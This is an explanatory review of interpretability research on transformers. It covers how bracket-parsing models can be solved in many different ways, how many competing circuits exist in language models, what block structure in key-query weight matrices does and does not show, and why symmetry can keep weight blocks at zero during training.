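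- For the converse, that a balanced model can be perfect, the first-layer vectors must be linearly independent at each depth, and a suitable value matrix and a six-layer feed-forward network must follow.

Standard GPT models add the residual stream before normalising. Wen and colleagues say that a similar balance condition is still necessary in these models but no longer guarantees perfect predictions at unlimited length. Matched pairs cancel, so the attention average shrinks towards zero as the string grows, while the residual vector does not.

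No real model is perfect at every length, so a second theorem covers nearly optimal models. When the loss on strings of length $N$ is small enough and the feed-forward network is reasonably smooth, the effect of one matched pair, relative to the attention output on a short reference prefix, is at most a constant divided by $N$. The limit shrinks with $N$ because a string can contain up to $N/2$ matched pairs, and their combined effect must not outweigh that of the open brackets.

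Wen and colleagues argue that restricting the model to two layers with a minimal first layer does not weaken their conclusion, because a larger model can contain the same solutions and pass them through the extra layers unchanged. They are right that these solutions exist in larger models, but their argument does not establish which ones training finds.

### Why one weight matrix cannot identify the model

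A related theorem concerns readings of a single weight matrix. It compares any transformer that has $L$ layers and bounded weights with a somewhat wider transformer that has $4L$ layers and random weights between −1 and 1. With high probability, some of the random weights can be set to zero, with the rest left unchanged, so that the second transformer closely approximates the first on all inputs of bounded size.

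The proof builds on an earlier result that a wide enough random network can be pruned to approximate any given linear map. Wen and colleagues use two random layers to approximate each layer of the target, and prune the remaining $2L$ layers until they pass their input through almost unchanged.

The pass-through layers can be at any depth, so for any single matrix in the random network, there are two prunings that agree on every entry of that matrix but approximate different transformers. Someone who inspected only that matrix could not tell which of the two transformers the pruned network approximated.

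The result is narrower than it may sound. The two pruned models differ in their other matrices, so a reader of the whole network could distinguish them. The matrix that they share is also part of a layer that does almost nothing in either model. For researchers who prune, the first half of the theorem matters more. A subnetwork that performs a task after pruning need not be something that training put there, since a random network already contains one. (Pruning experiments have also found circuits for a nonsense task.)

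### What training produces

Wen and colleagues tested whether training favours the stack-like solution even though many others exist. They trained two-layer, single-head transformers, usually 50 dimensions wide, on strings of fewer than 28 brackets with two bracket types and depth up to 4. Every model predicted the final closing bracket of a prefix with at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training. Most of the learned second-layer attention patterns were not stack-like, although the paper gives no count.

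This result does not directly contradict that of Ebrahimi and colleagues. Their models had four heads, any one of which could pass the test, while a model with one head has only that head in which to show the pattern. Together, the two results suggest that the pattern is common in some set-ups and uncommon in others.

Wen and colleagues also measured how much the patterns vary between training runs. They trained models from 40 random initialisations, ran each on the same 16 brackets, and summed the squared differences between each pair's heatmaps. The average was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without. Randomly generated patterns differ by 2.85, so two models trained in the same way resembled each other only a little more than random patterns do.

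With a minimal first layer, however, the average fell to 0.24. The theorem permits many different patterns in this design, yet training with different seeds led to nearly the same one. Changing the learning rate or the form of the first-layer vectors did change the pattern, but most of the results were still not stack-like. This is partly due to the design, because a minimal first layer discards position. A stack-like head should attend to `{` after `( ) { ( )` and to the first `(` after `{ } ( ( )`. In both cases the final token is the same and the candidates at depth 1 are one round and one curly bracket, so the head must prefer the same type both times and can't be stack-like in both. The standard models are therefore a fairer test of whether training favours the stack.

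In three-layer models, the first layer's attention was close to uniform and hardly varied between runs, as one would expect if it computes depth. The third layer's attention varied much more, at about 24 to 26 compared with 3.3 for random patterns. Trained heads can vary more than random patterns because they can concentrate their weight in different places, while random patterns spread it widely and so resemble each other.

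Readable patterns can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy its input, and it did so with more than 96% accuracy. Copying requires no parsing, and the residual stream can carry each token to the output without any attention. Yet some of the model's layers attended to closing brackets or to one type of bracket, which a person might mistake for steps in parsing.

### Balance and longer inputs

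The models did much worse on prefixes of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. If the balance argument is right, a model's accuracy on long strings should depend on how far the model departs from balance. Wen and colleagues measured that departure as the average effect of a matched pair relative to the reference output in the second theorem. Among models that had a minimal first layer and were trained on complete strings, larger departures were associated with lower accuracy on long inputs.

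They then added a penalty to the training objective based on how much the model's outputs for each string changed when up to four nested pairs were placed in front of it. Models trained with this penalty were closer to balance and more accurate on long inputs. When the training data consisted of prefixes instead of complete strings, the penalty still helped, but departure from balance no longer predicted accuracy. The penalty directly trains the model to ignore irrelevant brackets, so the improved accuracy is not strong evidence that balance itself was responsible.

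### From single parts to whole circuits

Wen and colleagues call methods "myopic" if they examine one component at a time. They say that readable attention patterns may still emerge, and that their results do not contradict work that aims to explain a particular model at the level of circuits. For example, a reader can learn nothing about brackets from the uniform model's heatmap alone, but could recover the whole procedure by also reading the value vectors and feed-forward network.

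Even reading the whole network does not show whether it has only one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using feed-forward networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough to list every candidate explanation. They followed the two usual strategies. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the output and then interpret its parts, and the second is to start from an algorithm and look for places in the network that track its variables.

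In a network trained on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, 85 different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. With the second strategy, Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings between algorithms and the network, even after keeping only minimal ones. As network size increased, one median count rose from 38 to 910,000 and another from 8 to 3,700. Networks trained on more tasks had fewer explanations, but they still found 3,209 circuits in part of a network trained on handwritten digits.

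These are toy networks without attention, and the counts depend on what qualifies as an explanation. Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that supports prediction and control may be useful even if others exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead hold that networks contain explanations that researchers can extract, and that an explanation's fit to a model's internal steps is well defined. If so, many of the circuits that match only the output would be wrong, and a stricter test should eliminate them.

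*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which several circuits explain the same behaviour. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Keeping only $A$, only $B$ or both reproduces the output. Choosing the smallest circuit does not settle the matter, because the circuits with only $A$ and only $B$ are the same size. However, if $A$ is set to 0 while $X$ is 1, the full network still outputs 1 because of $B$, while the circuit with only $A$ outputs 0, so that circuit is wrong. Setting $B$ to 0 instead rules out the circuit with only $B$, which leaves the circuit with both nodes. In larger networks, backup routes may operate only on some inputs, and finding a set of interventions that separates the candidate circuits is an open problem.

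### Many circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for competing circuits in GPT-2. Their main task was indirect object identification, in which the model has to supply the right name after a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They searched for a subnetwork that could still do this with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of their union. Chen and colleagues went on to find 20 subnetworks, and one with only three connections. After any one of those three was removed, the search still found a good alternative.

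They conclude that each circuit is one of many valid realisations, and that circuit discovery remains meaningful. They also claim that the alternatives coexist in normal operation, but the evidence for this is weaker. Two subnetworks can each be sufficient in isolation without the intact model using both. When they deleted the first subnetwork's connections and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly chance for a choice between two names, even though 1,193 of the second subnetwork's 1,289 connections were still in place. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the rest of the model interferes when it is not set to zero. The search also rewarded subnetworks whose removal damages performance.

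The same issue arises for groups of single neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one leading from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the first step alone, which usually made the model prefer the first step's answer, such as "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Where replacing all 12 changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too for 3 of 10 questions in one small model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third. Such pairs were more common when the model had been unsure, appearing in 13 of 15 cases below a chosen confidence level and 4 of 13 above it. Yavuz set that level after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data.

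However, different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Every circuit was for copying a token from an earlier occurrence of the same sequence, with tokens ranging from rare to common. The circuits' connections differed between frequency ranges, and even between repeated searches within one range. But connections found only with rare tokens, for example, also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core shared across most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues also swapped internal values between frequency ranges and found them interchangeable. As a check, they trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, and their method detected the difference.

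While Makou and colleagues varied the tokens under a fixed search procedure, *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the procedure, combining published choices of search method, ablation, metric and other settings on GPT-2's indirect-object task. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections, and the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than chance would predict (0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). The most common description attributed GPT-2's behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers.

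Differences in circuit size explain part of the low overlap. A third of the circuits had only 10 connections and some had 10,000, so a circuit of each size could overlap by at most 0.1%. But when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the part of the model identified as responsible (early, middle or late layers) still differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits.

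## What block structure in weight matrices shows

After a researcher multiplies a key-query matrix by the embeddings on both sides, each entry is a score between two named things. A heatmap of the result may show a few clear stripes, each corresponding to one step of a mechanism.

### From raw weights to named scores

Let $t_a$ be the embedding of token $a$ and $p_i$ the embedding of position $i$. If token $a$ is at position $i$, the residual stream there starts as $t_a+p_i$. The score between this query and a key at position $j$ with token $b$ splits into four terms (leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$):

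$$(t_a+p_i)^\top W_{QK}(t_b+p_j)=t_a^\top W_{QK}t_b+t_a^\top W_{QK}p_j+p_i^\top W_{QK}t_b+p_i^\top W_{QK}p_j .$$

If the columns of $E$ are all the token embeddings followed by all the position embeddings, the matrix $E^\top W_{QK}E$ has four blocks. Each first-layer score is the sum of one entry from each block.

| Query side | Key side | Meaning of a large entry |
|---|---|---|
| token $a$ | token $b$ | $a$ attends to $b$, wherever they are |
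| token $a$ | position $j$ | $a$ attends to position $j$, whatever token is there |
| position $i$ | token $b$ | position $i$ attends to $b$, whatever token is at $i$ |
| position $i$ | position $j$ | position $i$ attends to position $j$, whatever the tokens |

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, applied this expansion to the first layer of GPT-2. The expansion has six terms there, because GPT-2's queries include a bias that adds one term for the key's token and one for its position. (The key bias adds the same amount to every score in a row, so softmax cancels it.) The blocks alone don't give exact scores, because layer normalisation also divides each sum of embeddings by its standard deviation, which depends on the token and position together. Kamoda and colleagues trace GPT-2's high scores for the first token to this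 scaling factor.

The token-to-token block is still informative. In heads 4 and 7, the word piece "iens" has its highest score with "sap", which comes before it in "sapiens". In head 7, the top partners of "Jackson" include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each head's block separates such partners from other tokens, and the twelve heads scored from 0.29 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The position terms favour nearby tokens, whatever those tokens are. Together, the token and position terms would help the model join the pieces of a word, and the researchers found them without running the model on any text.

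### Three stripes in a trained model

Muşat and colleagues trained a two-layer model whose weights are clean enough to read in full. Each training sequence contains eight pairs, each an item token followed by a label token, and ends by repeating one of the eight items. The model must supply that item's label, completing A B … A with B. Every sequence uses new random tokens and starts at a random one of the 32 positions, so the model can't memorise the pairs.

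The residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, but the model uses only four subspaces of it. Each has 64 named directions, for 32 tokens and 32 positions:

- the original token and position embeddings
- the first head's copies of those embeddings
- the second head's copies of the original embeddings
- the second head's copies of what the first head wrote

The first head reads only the original embeddings. The second also reads the first head's copies, and the output layer reads all four subspaces. A single stripe dominates each of the three resulting matrices:

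| Matrix | Size | Blocks | Location of the stripe | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 key-query | 64 × 64 | 4 | query position against key position, just below the diagonal | attend to the previous position |
| Layer 2 key-query | 128 × 128 | 16 | query's own token against the token copied to the key, on the diagonal | attend to the position after an earlier match |
| Output | 32 × 256 | 8 | predicted token against the token copied by layer 2, on the diagonal | raise the logit of the copied token |

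The three stripes contain 95 of the 28,672 entries, or about 0.3%. The other entries are small but not zero, which Muşat and colleagues attribute partly to random initialisation and noise in training. Each layer-2 score sums contributions from all 16 blocks, so finding out whether the small entries matter together requires a deletion experiment.

The paper's formula puts keys on the rows, but its prose treats the row as the position that attends, which is the query. The table puts queries on the rows, as the prose does. In layer 1, the causal mask rules out keys on the rows, because each position would then attend to the next one. In layer 2, with queries on the rows, a final A attends to B's position, which holds a copy of A. With keys on the rows, a position would instead attend to earlier copies of the token before it, which would not retrieve B.

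### Block-sparse and block-diagonal

A matrix is block-diagonal if all its sizeable blocks lie on the main diagonal, so that each group of coordinates interacts only with itself. The weights of an induction head are block-sparse but need not be block-diagonal. In a simplified version of their model, Muşat and colleagues gave each kind of information its own coordinates, in the order token, position, copied token, copied position. They prove that half of the 16 second-layer blocks stay at zero under an idealised form of training. The matrix on the left marks the remaining blocks with asterisks, except for the induction link, which has strength $\beta_2$. The matrix on the right has the same blocks in the order token, copied token, position, copied position:

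$$\begin{bmatrix}\ast&0&\beta_2 I&0\\0&\ast&0&\ast\\\ast&0&\ast&0\\0&\ast&0&\ast\end{bmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\begin{bmatrix}\ast&\beta_2 I&0&0\\\ast&\ast&0&0\\0&0&\ast&\ast\\0&0&\ast&\ast\end{bmatrix}$$

Reordering the coordinates doesn't change any score. In the new order, the matrix is block-diagonal, with one large block for tokens and one for positions, and the induction link falls inside the token block. Whether the link counts as a cross-block entry therefore depends on how the researcher groups the coordinates. Someone who kept only the diagonal blocks in the original order would delete the link and therefore the induction head.

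Even in the new order, the link stays off the diagonal within the token block, because the top-left block compares the query's token with the key's own token. If its weights were large, a final A would attend to earlier copies of A. Comparing the query's token with the key's *copied* token moves the attention one position later, to B. In an attention heatmap of repeated text, these two behaviours produce stripes one column apart.

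### Any matrix is sparse in some coordinates

Rotating the coordinates can make a sparse matrix dense. Take a head with two-dimensional inputs, and rotate its axes by 45 degrees:

$$\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad R\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}R^\top=\begin{bmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{bmatrix},\qquad R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

For the query (3, 1) and the key (2, 5), the first matrix gives a score of 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The rotation turns these vectors into about (1.41, 2.83) and (−2.12, 4.95), and the second matrix gives 2 × 4.24 × 2.83 ≈ 24. Both matrices describe the same head, even though three of the four entries are zero in the first and none are in the second.

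The reverse is also possible for every matrix. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as

$$W_{QK}=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top ,$$

where the $u_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the $v_k$ are too, and the singular values $\sigma_k$ are never negative. With the $u_k$ as axes on the query side and the $v_k$ on the key side, the matrix is diagonal. This works just as well for a matrix of random numbers, so a sparse picture is not evidence of a mechanism if the researcher was free to choose the axes. The stripes in Muşat and colleagues' model are evidence because the axes are tokens and positions, which have a meaning apart from the key-query weights. A random matrix would almost certainly look dense on those axes.

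Even the embeddings are not fully determined by the model's behaviour. Adding one vector to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding leaves each sum $t_a+p_i$ unchanged, so the model behaves the same way, provided the token embeddings aren't also used as the unembedding. The blocks do change, by amounts that are constant along a row or a column. Horizontal and vertical bands are therefore partly arbitrary, but a diagonal stripe remains after the change.

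### Overlapping embeddings and singular vectors

Muşat and colleagues' model has 64 embeddings in 2,048 dimensions, where random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 token embeddings in 768 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. The entries of $E^\top W_{QK}E$ are still correct as scores, but a single link can make several entries nonzero. Suppose a head's only link is from token A to itself, $W_{QK}=t_At_A^\top$, and the embeddings of A and B have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5. The A–A entry is 1, A–B and B–A are 0.5, and B–B is 0.25. With more tokens than dimensions, training generally can't change one entry without changing others.

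Deeper layers add another difficulty because feed-forward layers write vectors into the residual stream that have no ready-made names. One alternative is to use the singular vectors of each head's key-query matrix as axes, as Franco and Crovella (2024) did for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. This matrix has at most 64 non-zero singular values, so each attention score is a sum of at most 64 terms of the form $\sigma_k(x_i^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_j)$. Usually 20 or fewer terms accounted for a score, and often only two or three did.

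The counting rule tends to produce small counts, however, because it discards the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms are 5, 3, 2, −4 and −5, they sum to a score of 1 and the rule keeps only the 5, although none of the others is negligible.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) provide a better test in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They measured how concentrated the terms are without discarding any, and compared the result with a control that randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values. During the training of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the terms became concentrated in heads used for the indirect-object task. The concentration disappeared under random rotation, so a few large singular values can't explain it.

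To explain why singular vectors might be meaningful, Franco and colleagues built a toy model in which each token's vector is a sum of features, which are directions that represent properties of the token. They trained a head to attend when one feature was in the query and another was in the key. The trained matrix had one large singular value, and its singular vectors pointed along those two features. They prove that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise, the singular vectors are the features adjusted for their overlap with others. Even with features almost as unevenly spread as any they measured in GPT-2, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

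In a real language model the features are unknown, so the concentration is only indirect evidence of a match. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors may instead follow directions that many features share.

Examining a head's singular vectors can separate functions that a single heatmap mixes together. *Beyond Components* (2025) reports directions for semantic separation, entity salience and sequence initialisation within one head. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) extends the idea to what the head copies. According to this paper, information passes between two tokens when they match a pair of singular vectors in the key-query matrix, the key token also activates a singular vector of the output-value matrix, and all the singular values involved are large enough.

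The Pythia results suggest caution about that last condition, because the largest contributions often came from some of the smallest singular values. A contribution is a singular value multiplied by how strongly the query and key vectors point along its two directions, so a small singular value can contribute more than a large one whose directions rarely appear in the inputs.

### Why a large weight can have little effect

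The same problem arises with named tokens. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic studied it in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens but a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. To make the feed-forward layer easier to interpret, they trained a transcoder, a wider replacement whose 4,096 features are each meant to respond to one thing. They then multiplied the weights together to get a direct link between every pair of tokens, positions, features and logits that can interact.

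This gave about 331 million links, more than 100 times the number of original parameters. Only about 2.1 million trained numbers determine the 16.8 million direct links from tokens to logits, so training can't set each link separately, and strengthening a useful one also changes others. Turner and colleagues call a link an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

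For example, the model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last input token, "IN", has its largest direct link to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. A reader of the weight heatmap would see this link first and might invent a reason for it.

Turner and colleagues score each link in two ways. Its **helpfulness** is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it, so a harmful link has a negative score. Its **effectiveness** is an estimate of how much removing it changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a link of weight $w$ to the logit of token $j$, the formula is

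$$\text{effectiveness}=\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\bigr],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the link's source, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. A link has little effect if its source is rarely active, or if its target is almost impossible whenever the source is active. Suppose two links have equally active sources. One has weight 2 and a target with probability 0.0001, and the other has weight 1 and a target with probability 0.1. The second is about 225 times as effective.

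The link from "IN" to "utions" is harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective links from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted those links by effectiveness, "utions" fell in the ranking and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The typical link from "IN" is about a third as large as the largest one, so a heatmap of these weights looks dense, but the typical link is 10,000 times less effective than the most effective one.

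The largest weights sometimes do show what a feature responds to. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest links go to the tokens that make up Chinese characters. Another feature responds to new lines in code, and its largest positive incoming links come from positions. But position also reaches this feature through the attention heads, and the two routes nearly cancel, so their total is almost constant. Someone who looked at only one of the two matrices would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

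Across the whole model, helpful and harmful links occur at every size, but the most effective links are nearly all helpful. In each family of links, the most effective helpful one is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Removing the least effective 70% of links raised the loss, initially 3.38, by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Choosing which links to remove by size instead did much more damage.

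Even so, the model did not become sparse. In a random sample of 7,765 links, 47.6% were helpful on average, although many of these effects were tiny. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the links provide 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is about 8 million, more than the number of parameters in the original model. Since a model can be dense in one basis and sparse in another, they suspect that a better basis would need fewer links, but they have not found one, and their measurements don't show that one exists.

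The stripes in Muşat and colleagues' model are clean partly because the model has spare dimensions. Its four subspaces need at most 256 of 2,048 dimensions, so separate links barely interfere with one another, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model, 4,096 tokens share 256 dimensions. A language model's weight heatmap can therefore lack visible blocks even if the model contains a circuit that would show clean blocks in a wider model.

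### Comparing trained blocks with constructed ones

A researcher can also work out which blocks a mechanism needs and then check whether training produces them. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) does this for a task with five tokens in which the next token depends on the last two. The probabilities differ between sequences, so the model must estimate them from what followed similar pairs earlier in the same sequence.

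In their construction, two first-layer heads copy the tokens one and two places back. Each position then has three groups of five coordinates, for the current token, the previous token and the one before that. The second layer compares the last two tokens of the query with the two tokens that came before each key:

$$W=\begin{bmatrix}0&\beta_1 I&0\\0&0&\beta_2 I\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

D'Angelo and colleagues call this a "block-diagonal shift", although the blocks lie one step off the diagonal. They are offset for the same reason as in the induction head. Each matching token adds $\beta_1$ or $\beta_2$ to the score. The head attends to keys in proportion to the exponential of their scores, and the model predicts the tokens at those keys.

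When the researchers trained all the weights of this architecture, the second-layer matrix developed the same two blocks. They compared the matrices by eye and gave no numerical measure of how close they are. In at least one of the trained models, the first layer started with the copying heads in place, so the model had to learn only the second-layer blocks. The researchers also trained a standard transformer with feed-forward layers and layer normalisation, but compared only its attention patterns and predictions with the construction, not its weights.

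The sizes of the blocks are meaningful in this setting because every token is a unit vector along its own coordinate and the task treats all tokens alike. On a version of the task where the more recent token better predicts the next one, the trained model had a larger $\beta_1$ than $\beta_2$. A construction in which only these two numbers were trainable predicted about as well as the fully trained models, which is evidence that the two blocks and the copying heads are enough to reach that performance.

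What the model computes depends on the strength of the blocks as well as their location. If both strengths are 100, the head in effect attends only to exact matches, and the model counts what followed them. This works badly in short sequences, where exact matches are rare. For a sequence of 64 tokens, D'Angelo and colleagues' formula for near-optimal predictions gives a strength of about 2. A key where both tokens match then gets about 59 times the weight of a key where neither does, and a key with one match gets about 8 times the weight, so the model also uses partial matches. A heatmap with colours scaled to the largest entry would look identical for both models.

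## Why training can leave whole blocks at zero

In Muşat and colleagues' standard model, three stripes hold nearly all the weight and most blocks are almost empty. Muşat and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model under idealised training, a symmetry in the training data keeps half of all the blocks at exactly zero. The proof would hold even if some other setting of those blocks solved the task better, so an empty block does not show that the model had no use for it.

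### A transformer that concatenates

The simplified model concatenates, which means that each layer appends its output to the end of the vector instead of adding it, so different kinds of information never share coordinates. Every position starts with a token vector of $D$ numbers and a position vector of $D$ numbers. The first attention layer appends a weighted average of such vectors, which makes $4D$ numbers, and the second doubles the length again to $8D$. With one row of $X$ per position and $\sigma$ for the softmax,

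$$H_1=\bigl[X\mid\sigma(XW^{(1)}X^\top)X\bigr],\qquad H_2=\bigl[H_1\mid\sigma(H_1W^{(2)}H_1^\top)H_1\bigr],\qquad \text{output}=H_2W^{(3)} .$$

$W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$ are key-query matrices, and $W^{(3)}$ is the output matrix. The heads have no output-value matrices, so they copy what they read unchanged. Muşat and colleagues regard this design as equivalent to a residual stream so wide that all its vectors are almost perpendicular.

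The task is again to recall a label, but with random vectors instead of a fixed vocabulary. A sequence contains $N$ pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items, and the model must output that item's label. Each pair has its own random position vector $p$. The item carries $p$, and the label carries $Mp$, where $M$ is a fixed matrix that swaps the two halves of a vector. A head that compares positions through $M$ can therefore attend from each label to its own item. The error is the squared distance between the output and the correct label.

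### From 28D² weights to 19 numbers

The three matrices contain $28D^2$ weights in 28 blocks of size $D\times D$. The theorem gives the form of every block at every step of training. Blocks that link tokens to positions are zero. Blocks that link tokens to tokens are multiples of the identity matrix $I$, and blocks that link positions to positions are combinations of $I$ and $M$. The first matrix, for example, is always

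$$W^{(1)}=\begin{bmatrix}\alpha_1 I&0\\0&\alpha_2 I+\alpha_3 M\end{bmatrix}.$$

| Matrix | Weights | Blocks | Blocks held at zero | Numbers that can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 key-query | $4D^2$ | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Layer 2 key-query | $16D^2$ | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Output | $8D^2$ | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The second layer has 12 numbers because four of its blocks compare tokens, with one number each, and four compare positions, with two each. In the output matrix, the four blocks that read positions are zero because the output has to be a token vector. With $D=32$, the matrices contain 28,672 weights, but 19 numbers describe all of them.

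### The symmetry argument

The proof compares the training data with a copy in which any rotation or reflection $E$ is applied to every item and label vector, and another, $F$, to every position vector. $F$ is chosen so that a label's new position vector is still $M$ times its item's. Muşat and colleagues assume that these transformations leave the data distribution unchanged, so every transformed sequence is as likely as the original.

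Suppose the weights already have the form in the theorem. The part of a score that compares token vectors $a$ and $b$ is then a multiple of $a^\top b$, and $(Ea)^\top(Eb)=a^\top b$, so the rotation does not change it. The position part is unchanged for the same reason. All attention patterns therefore stay the same, and the heads copy the rotated vectors instead of the originals. The output and the correct label both rotate by $E$, so the error stays the same.

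The gradient does change, but in a simple way. If a block $W$ links a query-side vector $x$ to a key-side vector $y$, it adds $x^\top Wy$ to the score. Each example's gradient on $W$ is then a sum of terms $g\,xy^\top$, where the number $g$ is the rate at which the error changes with that score. Rotation leaves $g$ alone and rotates $x$ and $y$. Averaged over the whole distribution, however, the gradient $G$ must be the same as before, because the distribution is the same. For the key-query blocks, this gives three conditions:

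$$\begin{aligned}\text{token to token:}\quad&G=EGE^\top\\\text{position to position:}\quad&G=FGF^\top\\\text{token to position:}\quad&G=EGF^\top\end{aligned}$$

Each condition must hold for every permitted $E$ and $F$, which leaves very few possible gradients:

- **Token to token.** Let $E$ flip the sign of a single coordinate. Every entry of $G$ that links this coordinate to a different one must then equal its own negative, so it is zero. Letting $E$ swap two coordinates shows that all the diagonal entries are equal. $G$ is therefore a multiple of $I$.
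- **Position to position.** $F$ has to respect $M$, so there are fewer permitted rotations and fewer constraints. Both $I$ and $M$ survive.
- **Token to position.** Leave the tokens alone and flip the sign of every position vector, so that $E=I$ and $F=-I$. Then $G=-G$, which is possible only if $G=0$.

The same reasoning applies to the output matrix. If the weights have the required form, the gradient does too. A step of gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights, so the weights still have that form after the step. All-zero weights have the form, so a model that starts with them keeps it throughout training.

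A single weight $w$ that links a token coordinate of value $a$ to a position coordinate of value $p$ adds $wap$ to a score. For each training example that pushes $w$ up, there is an equally likely example with the signs of all the position vectors flipped, which pushes $w$ down by the same amount. The two pushes cancel exactly only while the token-position weights are zero. Otherwise, flipping the signs also changes the scores, and the pushes generally differ in size.

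### When the assumptions fail

The theorem requires a start at zero, gradients averaged over the whole data distribution, and symmetric data. Ordinary training usually violates all three.

If the weights start at small random values, the token-position blocks are non-zero from the beginning, and the proof does not imply that training will shrink them. Muşat and colleagues treat the zero start as an approximation to small random weights, as is common in theoretical work, but its accuracy depends on how the initial deviations from zero change during training.

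Real training also estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and a batch almost never contains the exact mirror image of each of its sequences. The gradient for the token-position blocks then contains random noise that averages to zero but does not cancel at any one step. With 512 examples in a batch, this noise is typically about 23 times smaller than with a single example. Muşat and colleagues trained the simplified model with batches of this size, for up to 1,000 steps and with 4, 8 or 16 pairs per sequence. Their weight heatmaps show the predicted structure, but they do not report how much weight remains in the blocks that should be zero.

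If the data is not symmetric, the average gradient can be non-zero. For example, if certain items usually came first in the sequence, reversing only the position vectors would produce data unlike the training data, and a weight linking those items to the first position could reduce the error. According to *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024), training a neural network on data that lacks a symmetry will most likely not produce a model that has it. Natural text lacks symmetry under this reversal, since some words are much more common at the start of a document than elsewhere.

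### Staying at zero and returning to zero

Random starts and batch noise both move the weights slightly off the 19-dimensional subspace, and the theorem does not determine whether training then brings them back. *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth, 2023) studies this question for networks trained on symmetric data. Under certain conditions on the architecture, a network whose layers respect the symmetry keeps respecting it during training, but a point where training comes to rest may be stable only as long as the network stays exactly symmetric. According to *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025), a symmetric point that is stable under unrestricted training is also stable when training is restricted to symmetric networks, but the reverse does not always hold.

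A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. Let the error be

$$L(u,v)=(1-uv)^2 .$$

Changing the signs of both $u$ and $v$ leaves the error unchanged, so the gradient at $u=v=0$ equals its own negative and is therefore zero, as in the proof above. A model that starts there stays there, with an error of 1. The error is zero at $u=v=1$, so the solution needs both weights. If they start at 0.01 instead, they grow roughly exponentially at first and then approach 1. Someone who inspected the model that started at exactly zero would find both weights still at zero and might conclude that the task does not need them.

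A symmetry can therefore keep weights at zero even when the task requires them. In Muşat and colleagues' model, the theorem implies that, to a first approximation, a very small change to one of the zero blocks would not reduce the average error. It does not cover larger changes or changes to several blocks at once. A zero block may result from the symmetry of the data and the starting point, so on its own it is not evidence about which parts the behaviour depends on.

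*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) reports a case of this in a transformer with one attention layer and three heads. The next token depends on the previous 12 positions, which form three groups of unequal importance. In ordinary training, all the heads first attend to the most important group. One head then moves to the second group, and later another moves to the third.

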